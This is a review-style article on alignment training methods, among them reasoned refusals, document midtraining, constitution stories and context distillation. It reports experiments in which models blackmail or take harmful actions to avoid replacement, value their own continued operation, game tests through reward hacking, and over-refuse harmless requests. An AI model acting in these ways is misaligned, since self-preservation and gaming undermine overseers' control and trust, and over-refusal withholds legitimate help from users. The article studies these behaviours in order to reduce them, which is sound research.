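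The content of the reasons also mattered. The model fulfilled 80% and 72% of the harmless requests when the reasons named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), compared with 66% and 60% when the wording was generic ("this kind of behavior").

Another experiment shows that the stock refusals partly taught the model to refuse requests containing particular words. Kim and Kim added a refusal to only the roughly 51 training answers whose request contained a chosen word, while the other answers gave only reasons. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance hardly changed for requests containing "drug", "kill" or "steal". It also fell for requests containing "money", but this happened whichever word they chose.

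Training on 2,048 stock refusals instead of 256 made over-refusal worse, and Llama fulfilled only 16% and 20% of the harmless requests. With 2,048 sets of reasons, it still fulfilled 70% and 62%. A developer who trains a model on thousands of bare refusals to make it refuse reliably may therefore get over-refusal instead.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's results

The amount of training text cannot explain the gains. The two honeypot datasets that produced rates of 15% and 3% were about the same size, and the advice dataset was a tenth as large as either. The pattern also held when Kutasov and colleagues cut a subset of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each.

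Training on ethical subject matter is not enough either. Without the final rewrite, the advice data still consisted of dilemmas and answers sampled under a prompt about the constitution, yet the rate stayed at 19%. Those answers presumably gave reasons too, in which case it matters which reasons an answer gives and how well those reasons fit the advice.

Answer length remains a possible cause, because the rewrite may have made the answers longer and the researchers did not control for length. In Kim and Kim's experiment, one sentence of reasons worked about as well as a full paragraph and far better than a stock refusal of nearly the same length. That makes length a less likely explanation, but their models were much smaller and they measured refusals, not conduct in agentic tasks.

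The rewritten answers may simply have been better, which is harder to rule out. The final step could improve the advice and tone along with the reasons. An experiment to isolate the reasons would have to keep the advice and replace only the justification.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, did this on a small scale with concern for animals. They had GPT-4.1 answer 500 everyday questions several times each, then rewrite the answers so that animal welfare was a more explicit reason for the advice. A third version kept the advice and roughly the same level of detail but gave practical reasons instead. Asked about a harmless spider, all three versions recommend moving it outdoors, but the third says that this avoids a mess.

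Qwen3.5-4B, trained with thinking off, showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts after learning from either version with welfare reasons than after learning from the practical version. Neither the advice nor the level of detail can explain the difference. But the judge scored how much concern the answers expressed, and the practical version had left such concern out. The experiment shows that a model carries a style of justification into new questions, but not that it treats animals better when it has to act.

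A second experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy suggests that part of the benefit may come from something simpler than understanding. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 maths problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer opened with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. The rate stayed that high when training ignored the boxed answers, so the model did not need direct practice at boxing.

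The researchers attribute this to the model writing the sentence and then acting consistently with it. If they are right, the behaviour may fail when an answer is too short to include the sentence, but they did not test this. A neutral opening that described the question as one of a larger set also raised boxing to 62.5%, and they could not identify why. Other fillers produced rates between 21.5% and 44.5%. A developer who adds reasons to training answers should therefore also train a version with irrelevant text in the same place.

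If a stronger model rewrites the answers, the model trained on them might also pick up some of the stronger model's skill. That is unlikely in Anthropic's case, because Claude Sonnet 4 was both the rewriter and the model in training. Training on another model's rewrites can also hurt performance on other tasks. Qwen3.5-4B's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60% when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote its training answers. When Qwen3.5-4B trained on its own rewrites, it scored 67% to 69% but learned the intended traits less strongly than it did from GPT-4.1's.

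### What happens with a one-line request

Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether the model trained on advice handles terse requests well. In an excerpt from the blackmail scenario, the model sets out five options, rejects blackmail at length and accepts the shutdown. The test let it deliberate in the same way as it had in training, so the result does not show whether its conduct depends on that deliberation.

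A model trained on reasoned advice might reach different verdicts when it answers tersely. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assign blame differently depending on whether the prompt asks for the verdict or the explanation first, even though the facts of the dilemma stay the same. The shifts were concentrated in borderline cases. The study tested finished models, not models trained on reasoned advice, but a terse answer similarly forces the verdict to come first.

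Kim and Kim's results are the most direct evidence on short requests. Their training and test prompts were both brief, and only the form of the training answers varied. Learning from reasons made their models more willing to help with simple questions, not more cautious. The judge counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures. But the models could answer at any length, so the experiment does not cover replies that have to be short.

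A model can also do the right thing but add unwanted ethical commentary to a simple request. In de la Fuente and Conmy's animal welfare experiment, the trained model did not bring up animals when someone asked for help with a software project. They also deliberately trained a model to value its own continued operation, and that trait did come up where it wasn't wanted. In one test, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user asked several times for a short incident note, not a pitch, but the model still recommended keeping itself available, citing the context it had built up.

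Training on principles also seems to make models explain themselves habitually. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), models learned to reflect on written principles, and 91% of their refusals included an explanation based on a principle, while only 7.5% were blunt. Users probably welcome an explanation when a refusal would otherwise puzzle them, but the figures cover only refusals and do not show how often the models explain themselves when they help.

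No published work appears to measure whether training on reasoned advice changes how much a model moralises when it answers simple requests. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) has a definition that could be used for this. It counts a passage as moralising if the passage invokes a moral value, makes an explicit or implicit demand, and uses the value to support the demand. Suppose someone asks how to get a spider out of the bath. An answer that only explains how to use a glass and a piece of card meets none of the criteria. If it adds that spiders may suffer and so nobody should kill them, it meets all three. A developer could count the moralising answers to requests that call for no moral comment, and measure their length, before and after training. The definition comes from work on texts written by people, so human raters would first need to check that it also works on model answers.

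## Teaching the reasons through documents first

A developer can also give a model the reasons before training it on example conversations. In synthetic document training, the model learns from articles, stories and papers about how an assistant should behave and why. Another model writes these documents in the style of pretraining text rather than as chats. The answers in the later conversations can be short because the documents already cover the reasons. If this works, a developer might get principled conduct without the moral commentary that training on reasoned answers could teach.

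Li and colleagues call their version model spec midtraining, because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning. They generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss a model spec. The model trains on these documents as it did in pretraining, and then on demonstrations that follow the spec.

In the payment example, the documents might include an auditor's blog post about why the assistant insists on second approvals. The model could then connect a one-line refusal in the later chats to that reason, even if the refusal doesn't state it.

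### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous chats. They wrote chats in which an assistant states preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a taste for cheap, widely available things or a taste for American things would explain these preferences. They wrote a spec for each explanation and trained two copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, each on documents about a different spec. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

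The copy trained on affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and then on ordinary instructions, without the cheese chats, showed these values less strongly. The chats and the test questions both ask for simple preferences or opinions, so the experiment shows that a value can spread to new topics but doesn't test longer contexts.

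The effect is less dependable in other models. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, reconstructing the data that Li and colleagues had not released. They point out that documents praising American things could make a model more pro-American on their own. To find out whether the documents also change what the cheese chats teach, they calculated

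T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly a model shows the value after the training in brackets. A positive result means that documents and chats achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects.

Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, documents and chats reinforced each other for pro-American values (+0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04). Mistral Nemo showed the opposite pattern, with +0.01 for pro-American values and +0.20 for affordability. In three models, the America documents had a stronger effect without the cheese chats than with them. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the results vary enough that a developer can't assume documents will determine what a given model learns from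 ambiguous chats.

### From single-turn chats to the email agent

The safety experiment by Li and colleagues does test whether values carry over from short contexts to long ones. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained the models on the documents and then on single-turn chats, before running the agentic misalignment test, which involves long inputs, tools and a threat of replacement.

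Baines and colleagues later re-measured how often the released models took the harmful action. The table gives the original figure first and the new one second.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 68%, 67% | 54%, 51% |
| Chats with reasoning traces | 48%, 48% | 14%, 14% |
| Documents, then chats with reasoning traces | 5%, 3% | 7%, 11% |

The chats included traces in both of the last two rows, so the rows differ only in whether the documents came first. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on the chats alone reduced misbehaviour by 20 points, and adding the documents reduced it by another 43. On Qwen3-32B, the chats alone reduced it by 40 points, and the documents by only 7 more, or about 3 in the new measurement. The evidence for using documents therefore comes mostly from the older model.

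The training with traces follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason about a spec before answering. Li and colleagues also tried documents followed by chats without traces, and on both models this worked better than chats with traces and no documents. Documents can therefore partly replace reasoning traces, and behavior learned from answers without traces can carry over to a long task with tools. Documents without any spec-aligned chats worked much less well than the two combined.

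Li and colleagues then varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents helped at every size. Matching those results without documents would take about 40 times as many chats on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B, it would take about 60 times as many chats without traces, or 10 times as many with traces. At the largest sizes on Qwen3-32B, chats with traces worked about as well alone as with documents, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. These curves come from one training run each, and the test can't show which method is better when both are nearly perfect. Li and colleagues take the convergence as a sign that documents might add little to models that get a lot of reasoning training.

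### Whether the documents need to give reasons

A developer could write documents that give rules without reasons. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third, matched in length to the second, split the rules into many detailed subrules. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced misbehaviour compared with the rules alone.

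The explanations had a clearer advantage in the models' reasoning. After training on the bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

In a later experiment, the reasons made little difference. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on documents, then on chats, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for following a constitution. Their three constitutions shared five rules, covering harm, honesty, cheating on evaluations, favouring America and preferring certain cheeses. One constitution gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived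 the other four rules from American interests.

The models learned the preferences, and when asked why they held them, they gave the kind of reason they had been taught. On the agentic misalignment test, however, the constitution based on American interests left the rate of harmful actions roughly unchanged, and the other two raised it somewhat. The training reduced cheating on short, single-turn tasks but not on software engineering tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

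The content of the constitutions may explain the difference. None of the five rules concerned the model's own replacement, which Li and colleagues' spec covers at length. The constitution based on American interests forbids harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which has little bearing on whether a company's email agent should accept being shut down.

### Constitution documents and stories

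Kutasov and colleagues applied the same approach to Claude models, using far more text. To produce varied documents about Anthropic's constitution, they had Claude list about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude then drafted several documents for each subtype, and a fresh instance rewrote each draft. They also asked for some documents that were neutral or critical of the constitution.

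They also generated stories about AI characters who behave admirably. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. A narrator could describe a character's reasons and inner life, so the stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm.

Training on the constitution documents and stories together lowered an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model was then trained on a small, generic set of chats meant to make it usable as an assistant, not to teach particular values. Adding about 12,000 of the psychologically minded stories (30 million tokens) to other document sets reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The blackmail rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens, although the smaller sets differed slightly in content from the larger ones.

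Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the same content would work as well in chat form. They had Claude write a question for each document, used a lightly reworded version of the document as the answer, and trained separate models on these chats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it, but the difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values.

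They suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, because they learned most facts that way in pretraining. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts could instead teach it to make things up. The comparison measured knowledge and stated values, so it doesn't show that documents are better than chats at changing what a model does in a long task.

The experimental models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not merely memorised the constitution. The size of the corpus also varied between the models, which could partly explain the correlation.

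The researchers also tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, using four versions of a small Claude model. One trained only on generic chats. The other three trained first on constitution documents, and then one trained on generic chats, one on chats about harmlessness and one on chats about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The benefit of the documents persisted, and the reinforcement learning improved alignment further. But this reinforcement learning encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, and the researchers don't claim that documents would protect a model against training that rewards cheating.

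### OpenAI's weaker result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of documents from an earlier project, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). In that project, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. On multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the share of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

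The difference lasted through ordinary fine-tuning, which included safety data. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. In these tests, values from long documents carried over to a very short format.

OpenAI prepared three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. It trained the first on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and the second on the same number of documents in which the AI misbehaves. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

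On the multiple-choice questions, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in the original work. These two versions differed on only two of the seven chat tests. Aligned documents led to less blackmail, but misaligned documents led to better answers about difficult trade-offs in human well-being. In the agentic tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

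Training on either kind of document left the model at least as well aligned in chat as training without any such documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model, however the AI in them behaves.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
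|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussion of a spec on self-preservation | Discussion of a constitution, and stories | Scenarios in which an AI behaves well or badly |
| Amount | 41 million tokens | Up to 350 million | About 340 million |
| Value training afterwards | Single-turn chats that follow the spec | Little in the blackmail experiment, more in the reinforcement learning one | None |
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Experimental Claude models | Similar to o4-mini |
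| Main tests | Agentic misalignment | Blackmail and similar scenarios, and a broader assessment | Multiple choice, chat and agentic tasks |

The amount of text can't be the explanation, because Li and colleagues got a large effect from about an eighth of what OpenAI used.

The content of the documents is a better candidate. Each of OpenAI's documents describes what an AI did in one situation and why it avoided the alternative, but they don't set out a general spec for the model to follow. Fiction itself isn't the problem, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with only 14 million tokens of stories about AIs other than Claude. Unlike OpenAI's scenarios, those stories followed the constitution as a whole.

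The lack of later value training probably matters more. OpenAI left it out on purpose to isolate the effect of the documents, so its experiment resembles the version by Li and colleagues that used documents without spec-aligned chats. That version also did much worse than the two combined. However, the reduction from 65% to 19% at Anthropic is evidence that documents don't always need such chats, because the chats in that experiment were generic.

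OpenAI's model also had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks after the documents. That fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that documents might add little when a model gets heavy reasoning training. It doesn't fit Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the documents' effects persisted through reinforcement learning, but their training rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

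The choice of tests makes the disagreement look larger than it is. All three groups used scenarios from the agentic misalignment test, and aligned documents also helped in OpenAI's version of the blackmail scenario. Most of OpenAI's null results come from other kinds of test, including deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic. The fall from 68% to 5% is therefore good evidence about one family of scenarios but weak evidence about agentic behaviour in general. Training the same model on each kind of document, with and without value chats, and then running all the tests would help separate these explanations.

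### Teaching traits to Gemini 3 Flash

In a June 2026 research update, Google DeepMind studied training on documents and chats together, using a wider range of tests. The team used a short list of positive traits to build two sets of training data for Gemini 3 Flash. One set consisted of Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has these traits.

The other set contained single-turn chats, made in much the same way as Anthropic's difficult-advice data. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the scenarios and the answers, and the team filtered out unrealistic examples and near-duplicates.

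All four safety tests differed from the training chats. In one, the model acted as a therapist for a client with escalating delusions. In another, it was an agent with tools and had an incentive to break constraints to meet a performance target. The third was the agentic misalignment test. The fourth was a five-turn conversation in which an auditor model adapted its pressure to try to make the model violate a trait.

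Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, by mild to significant amounts, so in this model single-turn examples carried over to longer conversations and tool use without the documents. The documents were less dependable, improving results on most of the tests, but they often added to the benefit of the chats. General capabilities stayed mostly flat.

The documents were also much harder to get right. The team spent weeks without positive results, and its models often lost general abilities. The team suspects that starting from a pretrained model helped, because document training can damage a finished model's chat skills. Planning each document also seemed useful. The plans covered which trait the document would show, how the trait would appear and how the reader would learn why it mattered. The team did not test these changes separately.

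Training on complicated requests can worsen answers to simple ones, as happened with an early version of the chats. To teach good judgement about when to act, the team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when requests were unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". The team's explanation is that a model trained only on situations that call for a trait can reduce its training loss by learning to always show that trait. A developer can guard against this by including simple requests in both the training data and the test.

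The team also built a tool that finds overly common patterns in a dataset. One was emotional validation in the first sentence. Removing the examples that contained it reduced the habit from 26% of the trained model's answers to 20%. The score on the delusion test barely changed, so a safety score can fail to reflect a habit that users would notice. The team thinks documents have an advantage here because they can teach the substance of good answers without the format of a particular set of chats.

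### Knowing the values and acting on them

The first successful documents at Google DeepMind improved the model's descriptions of its traits before they reliably changed its behaviour. Baines and colleagues saw a similar gap in a controlled setting. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents that describe dispatchers as either following a fair-allocation charter or maximising profit. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same choice of crew. The prompts are detailed, at up to about 1,200 tokens, and the answers are very short and give no reasons.

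When the two motives later called for different crews, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the assignments, or 2%, to favour the opposing motive. After that, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. Short questions about the charter model's values would not have revealed the change, because in ordinary chat its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before.

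Training on documents first gave more protection in the agentic misalignment test. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the spec-aligned chats with answers that violated the spec, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When they replaced 20%, the rate with the documents returned to the model's original 67%.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests when training on documents fails. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that present reward hacking (gaming the score on a task) as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They wanted to stop a model that later learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways. The model endorsed the new view even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on coding problems, it became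 more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. In a second experiment, documents that linked reward hacking with unrelated ethical stances did produce those stances in models that learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones. This fits the cheese experiment, since a model is unlikely to associate cream cheese with affordability before training. It fits the blackmail results less well. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that models blackmail because they learned in pretraining to associate it with AIs in dramatic stories, then the constitution documents did override an existing association, at least in part.

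Even harmless further training can weaken the effect. de la Fuente and Conmy took the Qwen3-32B models released by Li and colleagues and continued training them on generic instructions paired with the original Qwen3-32B's answers. At the worst point, the model trained only on chats had lost 88% of its improvement on the agentic misalignment test, while the one that started with documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. The dispatcher model still answered short questions about values correctly after its choices had changed, so a developer who adds training after the value training needs to repeat the long agentic tests as well as the short questions.

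## Generating with a long prompt and training without it

Context distillation gives a model its principles through a prompt instead of through documents. The model answers requests that follow a long prompt, then trains on the same requests and answers without the prompt. This is the most direct route from elaborate contexts to terse ones, because each training example pairs a bare request with an answer the model gave when it had the long prompt. Kutasov and colleagues used it to get fuller ethical reasoning into their honeypot data. The answers can be any length, so a developer who wants terse ones has to ask for them in the prompt.

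### From a set of principles to a training pair

Suppose a developer writes 2,000 words of principles for a workplace assistant, including a passage that explains why some payments need a second signature. The developer puts the principles in the system prompt, adds a request for brief answers, and then asks, "How do I split this invoice so that neither half needs a second signature?"

The model replies, "I'd keep it as one invoice, because splitting it would bypass the check on who can send money. If it's urgent, you could ask whether someone else can sign today." The question and this reply become a training example.

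| | When the model writes the answer | When the model trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 2,000 words | none |
| Question | 14 words | the same 14 words |
| Answer | 30 words, sampled from the model | the same 30 words, as the target |

The developer needs to read or filter the answers before training, because a reply that opened with "According to the third principle" would teach the model to cite a document the user can't see. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained similarly kept writing clause numbers into its traces.

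Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, point out that distilling a prompt through a single query risks overfitting, and that using many varied queries is more robust. For the invoice principles, the queries should include cases where the right answer is to send the money.

### The objective

The method comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Their prompt contained 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. They then trained a model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it. In its general form, the training minimises

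L(θ) = Eₓ[ KL( p(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ) ]

where x is a request, c is the long prompt and y is an answer. The teacher, p, is the original model with the prompt, and the student, p_θ, is the model in training. KL(P ‖ Q) stands for Σ P log(P/Q), a measure of how far Q is from P that equals zero only when the two match. Teacher and student start with identical weights, so at first the prompt is the only difference between them.

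Fine-tuning on sampled answers, as in the invoice example, minimises the same KL divergence on average, because the divergence equals the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the teacher's answers minus a term that depends only on the teacher.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) made the method more general. The student could keep a short prompt, and the teacher's reasoning steps could be removed from its output so that the student learned only the final answer. In one experiment, the teacher saw a task description with worked examples, while the student saw only the raw input. Distillation raised the student's score on a measure of overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about three quarters of the gap to the teacher's 43.4, with inputs about an eleventh as long as the teacher's.

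Another experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how a student can learn the wrong condition for following an instruction. They gave each of four classification tasks a number and trained the student to perform the task whose number it saw. When each task appeared only with its own kind of text in training, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, because it had mostly learned to recognise the task from the text. When training paired every kind of text with every number, it scored 70% with the right number and only 16% with the wrong one.

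A developer could make the same mistake by distilling principles only through requests that look dangerous. The student might then apply them only when a request looks dangerous. The teacher's prompt should also include the 2,000 words about company money when someone asks for help with a thank-you note.

### Learning from the student's own answers

In the original method, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including openings that the teacher would never have written. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this by training the student on its own answers:

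1. The student answers a request without the long prompt.
2. The teacher reads the long prompt, the request and the student's answer, and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in that answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those points.

If the student begins its reply about the invoice with "You could bill it as two orders", a teacher that has the principles will give those words a low probability. Training then makes the student less likely to reply that way.

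Ye and colleagues also reverse the divergence, so the loss at each token is KL(student ‖ teacher). The order matters when the teacher has several good answers. Suppose the teacher gives a curt refusal half the time and an explained alternative the other half, while the student gives only the refusal. The reversed divergence is log 2, about 0.69, because the teacher also gives that refusal half the time. The original divergence is infinite because the student never gives the explained alternative. *PolicyAlign* (2026) defends the reversed order for safety training, arguing that the aim is to keep the student away from bad answers, not to have it reproduce every acceptable one.

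Ye and colleagues tested the method on a safety prompt with five guidelines on factual accuracy, opinion and fact, emotional tone, balance, and answer format. The models had to decide whether short texts were offensive or hateful and justify the decision. The table gives their accuracy on 500 texts.

| Model | No prompt | Prompt present | Distilled from teacher's answers | Distilled on its own answers |
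|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The distilled models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Their training used texts from the same datasets, which probably explains the difference. The reported scores for distilled models also average the three checkpoints that did best on the test, which inflates the results for both kinds of distillation.

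The gain for Llama-3.2-3B looks too large to come from better judgement. Its score before training, 30.7%, is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.8% for the same untrained model on nearly the same test, so the low score may partly reflect how the model formatted its answers.

A student that learned from its own answers scored between 0.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher than one that learned from the teacher's. Its clearer advantage was that it forgot less. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a smaller Qwen model, the version that learned from its own answers scored about four points higher on medical questions. The method doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, however. When Wang and colleagues used it to distill a medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on the hate speech task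 fell substantially.

Distilling from a frozen teacher also helped. The student scored 56.8% on the medical questions, compared with 50.0% when the teacher changed along with it.

In all of these results, models given only a short request kept behaviour that a long prompt had first produced. But they were judging other people's words, and they could write explanations of up to 512 tokens. A model can learn to label hate speech correctly without changing what it will do for a user.

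### When the prompt is a constitution

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, came closer to value training. They gave the teacher a safety constitution that sorts requests by risk and sets out how to respond to each kind. The student, Qwen3-VL-4B, which accepts images as well as text, was trained on its own answers, without the constitution in its prompt.

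The distilled model became safer but much less helpful. On one benchmark, judges preferred its answers to the original model's 64.5% of the time for safety but only 25.0% of the time for helpfulness, where 50% would mean no change. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and said they were widely considered abusive. The distilled model declined to help, condemned the practice in general terms and offered to suggest sanctuaries.

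The student's answers had very little overlap with the constitution's wording, so it had not copied the text. The problem began with the teacher, whose answers became shorter and more cautious once the constitution was in its prompt. The reversed divergence then made the problem worse, because it lets a student settle on the most common kind of safe answer and drop the rest. Adding some of the original divergence brought the helpfulness figure back to 45.9%, but the safety figure fell to 50.8%, about where it had started.

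To fix this, Wen and colleagues propose training the teacher first. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher learns from the original model's own answers to ordinary requests and from safe answers written by stronger models. The original model rewrites the safe answers, and the researchers sample the rewrites to match its usual answer length. After distillation from this teacher, the student won 77.8% of the safety comparisons and 81.3% of the helpfulness ones. The judges were language models, so a preference for longer answers may account for part of both the fall and the recovery.

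A developer can test a prompt before giving it to the teacher model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, calculate a prompt's flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the prompt changes the model's answer from unsafe to safe. They wrote 30 candidate prompts and trained three models with each of three prompts, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to less harmful behaviour after training, with no matching rise in over-refusal.

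The flip rate doesn't detect over-refusal, so the developer also needs to count how many harmless requests the prompted teacher refuses. Fu and colleagues address over-refusal by giving the teacher a separate prompt for harmless requests that encourages it to help. Someone must then label every training request as harmful or harmless, which is easy for a request about bomb-making but hard for the invoice question.

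Their measurements also suggest why a safety prompt can work on short answers. On harmful requests, the prompt changed the teacher's token probabilities mainly in the first ten tokens of the response, and the difference had largely faded after thirty. Much of the difference was in openers such as "Sure" and "Here". A short answer is therefore enough to capture the decision, at least when the choice is simply whether to refuse. Over a long answer, the prompt's other effects can interfere with training. *EOPSA*, another 2026 method of this kind, starts from the problem that hidden instructions also change the teacher's style, so much of the student's training goes to tokens unrelated to safety.

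### When the prompt comes back

A distilled model will probably sometimes run with the principles in its prompt. The developer may leave them there as a precaution, or a customer may paste in a similar document. Since the model has already learned the content, including it in the prompt should do no harm.

Wang and colleagues distilled prompts into students in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested each student with and without the original prompt. They measured accuracy and harm. Harm is the share of a student's correct answers without the prompt that became wrong when the prompt was restored. In 8 of the 14 combinations, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and caused high harm. In the others, the prompt still helped or made little difference. The table shows five of the 14.

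| Task and student | Accuracy without prompt | Accuracy with prompt restored | Harm | Harm after the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% | 1.6% |
| Hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 74.2% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% | 32.8% | 35.7% | 2.4% |
| Grid navigation game, Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% | 19.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7% | 61.6% | 15.9% | 14.3% |

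This happens because the loss moves the student's answer without the prompt closer to the teacher's, but has no term for the student's answer with the prompt. Both answers come from the same weights, so changing one also changes the other, in a direction the loss does not control.

The remedy is a second term that ties the two answers together:

L = KL( q(x) ‖ teacher(x, c) ) + β · KL( stop[q(x)] ‖ q(x, c) )

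Here q(x) is the student's distribution over answers without the prompt, q(x, c) is the same distribution with the prompt, and β, usually 0.5, sets the weight of the penalty. "Stop" means that training treats that copy of q(x) as fixed, so the penalty moves the prompted answer towards the unprompted one and not the reverse. The penalty requires one extra pass through the model per training step.

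The penalty reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, by an average of 7.2 percentage points, roughly halving the harm. A simpler method, training both answers to match the teacher, worked less well in the one setting where Wang and colleagues tried it. Accuracy with the prompt collapsed early in training and recovered only gradually.

The penalty hurts performance with the prompt when the student has not fully absorbed it. In one version of the navigation game, restoring the prompt raised the student's win rate from 73.4% to 86.5% without the penalty. With the penalty, the prompted win rate was only 70.1%, because the training had tied the better prompted answers to the worse unprompted ones.

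Some of the harm also comes from random sampling. The game and mathematics tests sampled answers, so a student could lose a game it had previously won even if the prompt had no effect. This probably explains the mathematics row, where accuracy barely moved but 15.9% of correct answers changed. The medical and hate speech tests always took the most probable token, so sampling can't explain the harm there. Each result comes from a single training run.

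The tasks were question answering, classification, games and mathematics, not value judgements. In hate speech classification, the task closest to safety, restoring the prompt changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +3.7 points across four models. Nobody seems to have measured whether a model that has learned a set of principles behaves worse when they are put back in its prompt. A developer can test this by adding another elaborate condition to the two-by-two test, one that restores the original prompt.

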